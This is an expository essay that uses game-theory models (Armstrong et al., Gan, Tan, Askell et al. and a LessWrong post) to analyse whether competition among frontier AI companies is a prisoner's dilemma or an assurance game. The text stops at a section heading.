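# Whether frontier AI racing is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

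## The question and the games it distinguishes

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete to reach each new level of capability first, and both they and their critics call this competition a race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow the rate at which its best models improve. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). The companies nonetheless kept competing, and Kim writes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* (2026) that nobody wants to be the first to ease up.

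Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers more than one explanation for the race. Each firm might gain by racing whatever its rivals did, even if they stopped. Or each might be willing to stop if the others did, and race only because it doubts that they will. In both cases the firms race, and their executives can truthfully say that they would prefer a slower race but cannot slow down alone.

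Commentators usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term in its headline, and Martin applies it to how the companies see their own position. But he explains it by saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, an assurance that the rival will hold back does not help, because the firm that receives it still does best by racing, so a firm that would slow down on that assurance is playing a different game.

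### What the firms choose between

A frontier firm develops AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Martin counts four at the top in late 2026: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Racing means advancing capability as fast as the firm can. Restraint means advancing more slowly than the firm could, or pausing, so that safety work can catch up. Amodei and others call the milder form pacing. Martin thinks an indefinite pause is impractical because people in the industry believe that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. The hope is that pacing will slow development enough for guardrails to be ready in time.

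Each firm makes this choice through a few routine decisions. It divides its computing power between research that makes models more capable and work on testing and safety. It also decides when to begin a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), how large to make it, and when to release the model. A firm that postpones a release but continues training gives up revenue while its capability keeps growing, so a late release is weak evidence of restraint. But a firm that halts training, as Axios reports OpenAI did after a security breach in the summer of 2026, loses ground in the race itself.

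The simplest model reduces all this to two firms, each of which either holds back or races without knowing what the other has chosen.

### Four payoffs and the games they make

Each firm faces four possible outcomes, and a letter represents the firm's payoff in each, all things considered. R is its payoff when both firms hold back, T when it alone races, P when both race, and S when it alone holds back. These standard letters are short for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). In each cell below, Firm A's payoff comes first.

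| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **Firm A races** | T, S | P, P |

The kind of game depends on how the firms rank these outcomes. A prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. With 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, the firms' version looks like this:

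| Prisoner's dilemma | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B holds back, Firm A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If Firm B races, Firm A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose, and the same holds for Firm B. Both race and get 2, though both could have had 3. Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both race, a firm that stops alone falls from 2 to 1, and in every other outcome a firm that is holding back would gain by racing.

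Firm A can reach this conclusion knowing only its own payoffs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is true of any player with a dominant strategy, so better information about the rival would not change Firm A's choice.

Now exchange the top two ranks, so that a firm likes mutual restraint best and racing alone second best:

| Assurance game | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
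|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Firm A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B races, Firm A still does better by racing, getting 2 rather than 1. If Firm B holds back, Firm A now gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing, so neither strategy is dominant. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, since a firm that stops alone falls from 2 to 1, but mutual restraint is now one too, since a firm that breaks away from it falls from 4 to 3. When one firm races and the other holds back, either would gain by switching to match the other. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Its full definition is R > T, R > P and P > S, which leaves open whether a firm that races prefers its rival to race too.

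The other two games are deadlock and harmony. In deadlock (T > P > R > S), racing is dominant and both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no shared loss to fix. In harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

| Game | Ranking | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
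| Assurance game | R > T, R > P, P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back; both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

In every game except harmony, a firm will race if its rival is racing. Seeing every frontier firm race, or refuse to stop first, therefore cannot show which of the other three games they are in. A firm reveals whether it ranks T above R by what it does when it sees its rival truly hold back. Firms have rarely been in that situation, and much of the disagreement about AI racing is over what they would do in it.

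The two firms may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose racing is dominant for Firm A, while Firm B would hold back if Firm A did. Firm B can work out that Firm A will race, so it races too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a variety of prisoner's dilemma, because both firms end with P although both would prefer R.

### How much confidence a firm needs

In an assurance game, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other firms to do. The standard illustration comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A party of hunters can take a deer only if each man keeps to his post, but a hunter who sees a hare within reach will leave to chase it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to the story. A hare is worth 3 to a hunter whatever the others do, a share of the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone yields nothing. Hunting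 deer together is therefore best for everyone, but it is riskier than hunting hare.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for firms. Let p be the probability, in a firm's estimate, that its rival will hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back does better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a firm does better by holding back (at exactly that probability the two choices tie):

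**q = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))**

P − S is what a firm loses by holding back when its rival races. R − T is what it gains by matching a rival's restraint instead of exploiting it. The threshold rises with the danger of being left behind and falls as a firm places more value on joint restraint over a solo lead. For Skyrms's hunters, q is 3 / (3 + 1), so a hunter should stay at his post only if he thinks it at least 75% likely that his partner will. The ranks 4 to 1 cannot supply a threshold because they give only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are.

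A prisoner's dilemma has no threshold. R − T is negative, so the left side of the inequality never exceeds the right, even when p is 1.

A choice is risk dominant if it does better when the rival is thought equally likely to race or hold back. Racing is risk dominant when T + P > R + S, or equivalently when q is above one half. Skyrms's hunters are in the same position, so a hunter with no idea what his partner will do should chase the hare, even though both know that the deer would be better for both. Firms in an assurance game can likewise keep racing indefinitely even if none of them is greedy or mistaken about the stakes.

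### Safety as a public good

The usual argument that AI racing is a prisoner's dilemma starts from the premise that a lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who did nothing to supply it. When one firm slows down and the danger falls, its rivals are safer too, but the firm that slowed loses customers and falls behind. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the slowing to the others, which economists call free riding. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) observes that game theorists have usually modelled public goods as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

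Whether a public good creates a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the contributions combine. Suppose that restraint lowers a firm's payoff by 4 units, and that if both firms hold back, the added safety is worth 6 units to each.

If each firm's restraint supplies half of that safety by itself, it is worth 3 units to each firm whatever the other does. Mutual restraint leaves each firm with 6 − 4 = 2. A firm that races while its rival holds back gets 3 from the rival's restraint. A firm that holds back alone gets 3 − 4 = −1, and mutual racing gives each firm 0. The payoffs rank 3 > 2 > 0 > −1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

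Now suppose one firm's restraint achieves nothing while the other races, perhaps because either firm could cause the catastrophe. Mutual restraint still gives each firm 2. But a firm that races gets no safety even if its rival holds back, so T and P are both 0, and a firm that holds back alone loses 4. Mutual restraint is now the best outcome for each firm, and the game is an assurance game with a confidence threshold of 4 / (4 + 2), or two thirds. P2P Foundation's *Assurance Game* likewise defines the game as one in which neither player can supply enough of the good alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with David Hume's two oarsmen, whose boat moves only if both row.

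The cost and the joint benefit are the same in both examples, but changing the cost can also change the game. In the version where each firm's restraint counts separately, a cost below 3 would produce harmony and a cost above 6 would produce deadlock. Knowing that safety benefits everyone is therefore not enough to identify the game. When Katja Grace argued in a 2023 essay for Time that AI differs from a classic arms race, she listed among the factors that matter how much safety a slower pace adds and how far one party's safety work lowers the risk for all. These are questions about the technology that game theory cannot answer.

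The arithmetic above also leaves out the harm that a racing firm does to a restrained rival. A free rider benefits from what others provide but does not injure them. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes this from what he calls foul dealing, where a player gains by hurting those who cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a job applicant who lies and so ruins the chances of the honest ones. An AI firm that races against a restrained rival does both. It benefits from whatever safety the rival's caution provides, and it takes the rival's customers and perhaps its lead. These gains at the rival's expense raise T, which can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. They also lower S, so if the game remains one of assurance, firms need more confidence that their rivals will hold back before they do so themselves.

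### Isolation and assurance

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the two games in a paper about saving, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Hammond (2008) restates the distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In what Sen called the isolation paradox, each of many players has a dominant strategy of not contributing, although all would prefer that everyone contributed. Anyone who contributes anyway is likely to be isolated. In what he called the assurance problem, contributing is a player's best reply if and only if all the others contribute. Skyrms notes that the name "assurance game" comes from Sen's paper.

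Sen's version has many players, which makes assurance harder to achieve than the two-firm table suggests. A firm with three rivals needs all of them to hold back, since any one could spoil the result by racing. If it gives each rival an even chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all three do so is one in eight. To reach a threshold of two thirds, it must be about 87% sure of each. Hume described this difficulty in the eighteenth century, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Skyrms cites laboratory experiments that support him.

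Hammond remarks that anyone who cares about the common result should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. One way is to change the payoffs directly, for instance by penalizing racing. Another is to repeat the game. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. He compares two strategies: always defecting, and cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Two players who follow the conditional strategy expect 7.5 each in total. A constant defector facing a conditional cooperator expects only 7, because the other player stops cooperating after the first round. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector expects 4. With these two strategies, the repeated game is an assurance game, in which conditional cooperation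 is the better choice if the chance that the other player will also choose it is above two thirds.

Repetition helps only if the players stand to lose enough in future rounds by defecting now. With these payoffs, defection becomes dominant again once the chance of another round falls below one half. If the players know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A firm that expects a single breakthrough to decide the race is closer to that situation than one that expects decades of competition.

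### Why the answer matters for policy

If frontier firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, openness and good intentions will not stop them from racing. Even a firm that could inspect its rival's training runs and confirm that they had stopped would still do best by racing. A firm would keep a pledge to stop only until breaking it benefited the firm. The firms need an outside authority to impose penalties that outweigh the gains from racing, and they could sincerely ask for one while racing as hard as they can.

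If the firms are in an assurance game, each wants to keep an agreement as long as the others do, and the obstacle is doubt about whether they will. Measures that raise confidence, such as disclosure, outside inspection and commitments that rivals can verify, might then be enough without penalties. A single firm's example might also be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that when players in a stag hunt move in turn and can see each other's moves, the first hunts stag and the second does the same. In a prisoner's dilemma played in turn, the second player defects even if the first has cooperated.

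Mistaking either game for the other does harm. If governments rely on transparency when the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the most cautious firm gets the worst payoff in the table. Telling firms in an assurance game that their rivals will race no matter what leads any firm that believes it to race, which gives its rivals good reason to believe the same of it.

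## The case that racing pays whatever rivals do

A firm that speeds up keeps the customers it wins and improves its chance of leading. The danger it adds falls on everyone, but the firm counts only its own share of the loss. The case for calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma rests on this imbalance. If the gain from speed exceeds a firm's share of the added risk, whatever its rivals do, then every firm races, even those whose leaders fear the result. Whether the gain is that large depends on how much a lead is worth and how much danger one firm's speed adds, which researchers have tried to work out with a handful of formal models.

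### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, a disaster ruins every team. A team gets 1 from winning safely, 0 from a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

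Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, and that all n teams have settled on the same safety level s. One team now lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, to it. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely by ε to fail. The team stops cutting when the gain, esε/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

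**s = μ / (en)**

or complete safety if the expression exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose that μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, and e, the enmity between teams, both equal 1. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five, each chooses one fifth, and the probability rises to 80%. Extra teams add danger because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so loses less by making its own AI unsafe. Halving the enmity lowers the probability of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A higher μ also makes the race safer.

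The race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins. Suppose it leads the second team by Δ and sets its safety level at s. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below s, and would then get at most s − Δ instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. The attempt is not worth making if es is no more than Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being challenged is Δ/e. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the probability of disaster is 67%, against 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own. More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the formula for this case gives a risk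 of 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

The two-team example resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each team would expect a payoff of 0.5 if both were completely safe, but expects only 0.25 in equilibrium. A team facing a completely safe rival does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival then has reason to go a little lower, and the two keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of one half. This result depends on the teams being able to make small cuts. If they could choose only between complete safety and a level of one half, a team that cut alone would expect 0.44, less than the 0.5 it would get if both stayed completely safe, and they would be in an assurance game.

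The gap between winning and losing drives firms to cut safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) showed this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a pledge under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. The losers value those causes too, so losing is less bad for them. Without the pledge, a leader with a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1 can sustain a safety level of only 0.25. If the firms pledge 80% of the prize to causes they value three quarters as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls to 0.25 and the leader can sustain complete safety.

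### Racing for a prize of negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance determines capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed makes a firm more likely to get there first, while safety lowers the risk of what the economists call doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

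The model also has a critical market size above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms still race. In an account of the research by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The firm might prefer that nobody build AGI, but it cannot bring that about alone, so it compares racing with standing aside while others race.

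This would explain how executives can warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that a firm may call for regulation because rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure to cut its own safety budget.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the cutoff. With few competitors, Dziuda says, extra resources can leave room for safety as well as capability.

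One of the findings is that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This seems to conflict with the idea that rivals will race regardless, and it could not happen in a prisoner's dilemma with only two choices. It can happen when firms choose from a range of speeds, since a firm may race less hard against a slow rival and still race. Working out how much less hard requires numbers.

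### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models firms competing through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N firms chooses a share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share constant throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Faster research gets a firm to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe in any firm's systems destroys every firm's stake. If there is no catastrophe, each firm keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π. A firm is more likely to win the prize the earlier it finishes relative to the others.

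Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the takeoff period to get a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). He then asks how much H would fall if all firms delayed together by a month. This reduction is V, the value of a month. A value of 1% means that the delay lowers H by 0.01.

Now consider one firm, level with its rivals, that thinks of arriving a month later on its own. The hazard falls by only V/N, because the rest comes from the other firms' systems. The delay costs the firm the monthly discount rate r, since its money comes later. It also costs the firm some of its chance at the prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early counts. A firm level with its rivals wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying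 by the prize, and dividing by the firm's expected stake of Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain between them. The firm accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives the condition in Gan's form:

**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. Under a common rule that delays every firm by a month, the hazard falls by the whole of V and no firm loses ground to another, so the hurdle is only r. With three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the racing hurdle has these parts:

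| Part of the hurdle | Formula | % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Danger to rivals that the firm ignores | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| **Racing hurdle** | **Nr + κ(N − 1)π** | **8.25** |

A racing firm therefore accepts a month's delay only if it adds 33 times as much safety as the firm would require under a common rule. In Gan's baseline, the racing firms put half their computing power into research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. The firms can still finish with so small a share because computing power in the model doubles every six months, so a slower firm has far more of it at each later stage. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best version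 would give a 30-month takeoff and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's formulas also yield the payoffs of a simple game in which each firm chooses either the racing share or the common-rule share. With B at 1 and the prize at 3, as in his baseline, a firm expects about 1.6 if all three hold back, 2.2 if it alone races, 0.5 if all race and 0.3 if it alone holds back. This is the prisoner's dilemma ranking, and racing also does better when only one rival races. A firm that breaks away raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to about 40%, but it still expects more because a lead of more than four years makes it almost certain of the prize if it survives.

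One firm's restraint achieves little in this model:

| Restrained firm's research share | Rivals' share in response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the rule bound all three | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals do slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect, but they stay well above the restrained firm's pace. A firm that goes all the way to 0.06% reduces its own chance of winning the prize from one third to about 1%. In the baseline, rivals don't respond to very slight restraint, and if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the business, they would respond to it by speeding up.

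### More competitors and shared findings

Adding firms raises the hurdle, because each new rival has customers a firm can take. With the prize fixed at three times B, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two firms and 10.6% for four. Two firms would devote 11% of their computing power to research and run a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% chance. Gan, unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, assumes that each firm keeps its own computing power when another joins, but he reaches the same conclusion. But if every new firm brings its own full hazard, each may race less hard as the field grows, though the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five firms.

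Open publication has the opposite effect. If every firm published its capability findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Extra research by one firm would bring both arrival and danger forward for everyone, so each firm would choose the pace that a common rule would set. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes the race worse, but they model a different kind of information. Their teams learn how far along a rival is and can judge how much safety to give up to beat it. In Gan's model, firms get the rival's actual results, so there is no lead left to fight over. In practice, firms would release findings late and hold some back, and what they did release would also reach foreign competitors. Audits of safety work don't have this effect, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 leaves the racing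 hurdle unchanged because it sets no limit on speed.

### How much the calibration can bear

None of these figures is an estimate of what real firms face. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of firms from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. He also assumed that racing firms would spend half their computing power on research, then set κ so that this would be their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for leadership would have to be for firms to race that fast in a world that dangerous, not whether it is that strong. A month of delay at that speed is worth about 8.3%, and discounting and ignored danger explain a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest.

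Other assumptions give a milder dilemma. If the prize made up a quarter of the total stakes instead of half, with κ unchanged, firms would spend about 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the refitted hurdle would be 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The rule would then lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If the full-speed chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would give an equilibrium in which firms spend half on research, because discounting and ignored danger alone push firms past it. The fit also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months.

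The contest and the ignored danger reinforce each other. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each firm count all the hazard from its own research lowers it to 33%. Either change alone would end racing at anything like half of computing power. If a head start counted about a quarter as much as Gan assumes, a firm would no longer gain by jumping from the common pace to full speed, but it would still gain by going slightly faster than the others, much as the teams in the older model gain by small cuts in safety.

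Two of the model's assumptions favour a prisoner's dilemma. First, the firms' hazards add up, so one firm's slowdown removes the same amount of hazard whatever the others do. This is the condition under which a public good can produce a dilemma. Second, the firms set their research shares permanently, so none can make its slowdown conditional on the others slowing down.

### Does a shared catastrophe drop out of the decision?

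Gan's firms give the catastrophe some weight, though too little. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they should give it none. His two players are states, chiefly the United States and China, but the argument would apply equally to firms. Each can deploy AGI or wait, and if one deploys, the other becomes the follower. Let W be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the probability of catastrophe and D the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

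Leader: (1 − q)W − qD − I

Follower: −qD

The catastrophe term qD is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player prefers to lead whenever (1 − q)W exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose q is 20%, W is 20, I is 8 and D is 100. Leading is worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and following is worth −20, so the player deploys even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, leading is worth −192 and following −200, so leading is still better by 8. Tan calls the range of W in which this happens the suicide region. When D is 100, it runs from 10, where leading starts to beat following, to 35, where leading breaks even. A larger D raises the upper end and doesn't change the lower end, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

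The cancellation requires the probability of catastrophe to be the same whether the player deploys or waits. Tan says as much when he compares AGI with nuclear deterrence: in the AGI race, he writes, waiting has no effect on the likelihood of global catastrophe. Without that assumption, let q′ be the probability if the player waits. The advantage of deploying becomes

**(1 − q)W − I − (q − q′)D**

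and D disappears only if q and q′ are equal. In the example with D at 100, the player should wait if doing so lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points. With D at 1,000, a reduction of more than 0.8 points is enough. A larger catastrophe gives more weight to any difference the player can make.

That difference can also favour racing. If a player believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, it will expect waiting to raise the probability of catastrophe, so D matters again as an added reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It implies that the players who most fear catastrophe may race hardest if they are also the most confident in themselves.

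When firms each run their own dangerous systems, one firm's restraint probably reduces the risk of catastrophe but doesn't fully control it. In Gan's baseline, near-total restraint by one firm lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. When speed itself adds to a shared danger, the size of that danger can strongly affect whether firms keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that low risk sustains perpetual racing while high risk rules it out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find something similar for when two firms deploy a technology if they are liable for part of the harm they cause. A first-mover advantage can make both deploy too early. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem becomes too little early deployment, because each firm hopes to learn from the other's experience. At still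 higher risk, neither deploys early.

Tan replies that the race has already begun, so a player must take its rival's acceleration as given. Against a rival about to deploy an equally dangerous system, q and q′ may well be equal, and racing is then the best reply, as it is in an assurance game. The two games differ in the best reply to a rival that waits. If the player waits too, nobody deploys and q′ is zero. In the example with D at 100, mutual waiting is worth 0, while deploying alone is worth −12 and waiting alone −20. If both race and each is equally likely to come first, each expects −16. These payoffs make an assurance game, in which a player should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to wait. With D at 1,000, the threshold falls to about 2%. Every case in the suicide region is an assurance game, because the region consists of the cases in which deploying first is worth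 less than zero.

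## The case that firms would hold back if rivals did

A firm that builds a dangerous system while its rivals wait can still lose everything to that system. If the danger is large enough, the firm's payoff from racing alone (T) falls below its payoff from joint restraint (R), which removes the temptation to defect that defines a prisoner's dilemma. Tan's players were in this position in the cases where mutual waiting removed the risk of catastrophe. On this argument, frontier firms are in the same position, and each would hold back out of self-interest if it trusted the others to do the same.

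### Five conditions that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask when competing AI companies would keep investing enough in safety. They use "cooperation" to mean keeping that investment at an acceptable level, so companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. Such cooperation is a milder form of restraint than a pause.

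Askell and colleagues treat the problem as one of collective action, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it would do better by defecting. The social theorist Jon Elster had used a stricter definition, under which defecting must be the better choice regardless of what others do. Askell and colleagues require only that it be the better choice "given what we expect others will do", so their definition covers assurance games as well as prisoner's dilemmas.

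A company in their analysis compares the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, which is the same comparison that gives the confidence threshold. Five conditions tilt it towards cooperation:

| Condition | What it means for a firm |
|---|---|
| High trust | The rival is more likely to hold back |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint (R) is worth more |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone (S) costs less |
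| Low advantage | Racing alone (T) is worth less |
| Shared downside | Joint racing (P) is worth less |

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, any of the five factors makes restraint more attractive. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm will exploit a restrained rival unless the reward for mutual restraint (R) rises or the payoff from exploiting the rival (T) falls. Askell and colleagues therefore consider the stag hunt easier to solve. A company that visibly trusts a rival more can also give that rival a reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. A close contest makes cooperation harder because each leading company has more to gain by cheating and more reason to expect its rivals to cheat.

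Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI development will become a collective action problem. But in a footnote they describe a company that wins the race with a system it considers worse than building nothing. The company would have raced only because it thought a rival's system would be even worse. If it could have counted on the rival to stop, it would have stopped too.

### When racing alone stops paying

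*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by Ikaxas, who teaches philosophy, builds a model around this possibility. Two players, which could be firms or states, each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If only one builds, it wins. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's system is misaligned with probability p, in which case the winner loses control of it and both players get the catastrophe payoff D. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets L. D and L are negative. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. The four payoffs are

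R = 0

T = (1 − p)W + pD

P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

S = (1 − p)L + pD

The catastrophe term pD appears in every payoff except R. When the rival races, a firm compares P with S, and the term cancels just as it did in Tan's argument. P is larger by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, so racing is always the best reply to racing. When the rival holds back, the firm compares T with R, and nothing cancels. Racing alone is worse than joint restraint if p|D| exceeds (1 − p)W, where |D| is the size of the loss. Solving for p gives the crossover:

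**p\* = W / (W + |D|)**

The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so L = −W. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma below p\* and an assurance game above it.

L does not appear in the formula, which is the post's answer to the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them but cannot build AGI without using it, so a player that holds back has no way to retaliate. In his view, restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The crossover is 50% when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

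With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that p\* is 10%, the payoffs are:

| Chance of misalignment (p) | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 12% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Assurance game | 81% |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Assurance game | 44% |

At 5%, a firm gains half a unit by racing alone, and no assurance about its rival will stop it. At 12%, it would lose by racing alone, but it still needs to be about 81% sure that the rival will hold back before it does so itself. When L = −W, the confidence threshold simplifies to

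**(1 − p)W / (p|D|)**

which is 100% at the crossover and falls as the danger grows. Restraint becomes risk dominant when the threshold drops below one half, at p = 2W / (2W + |D|), or about 18% with these numbers. Between 10% and 18%, two firms with no idea of each other's intentions should both race, even though each likes joint restraint best.

According to the post, an agreement is feasible anywhere above the crossover, but verification and assurance are the hard part. They are very hard just above the crossover, because a firm there would hold back only if it were nearly certain that its rival would too.

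Ash's fear of losing also matters more than the crossover formula suggests. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the crossover stays at 10%, but the threshold at a 20% chance of misalignment rises from 44% to about 62%. Some firms that would have held back now race, although they are still in an assurance game.

### Grace's suicide race

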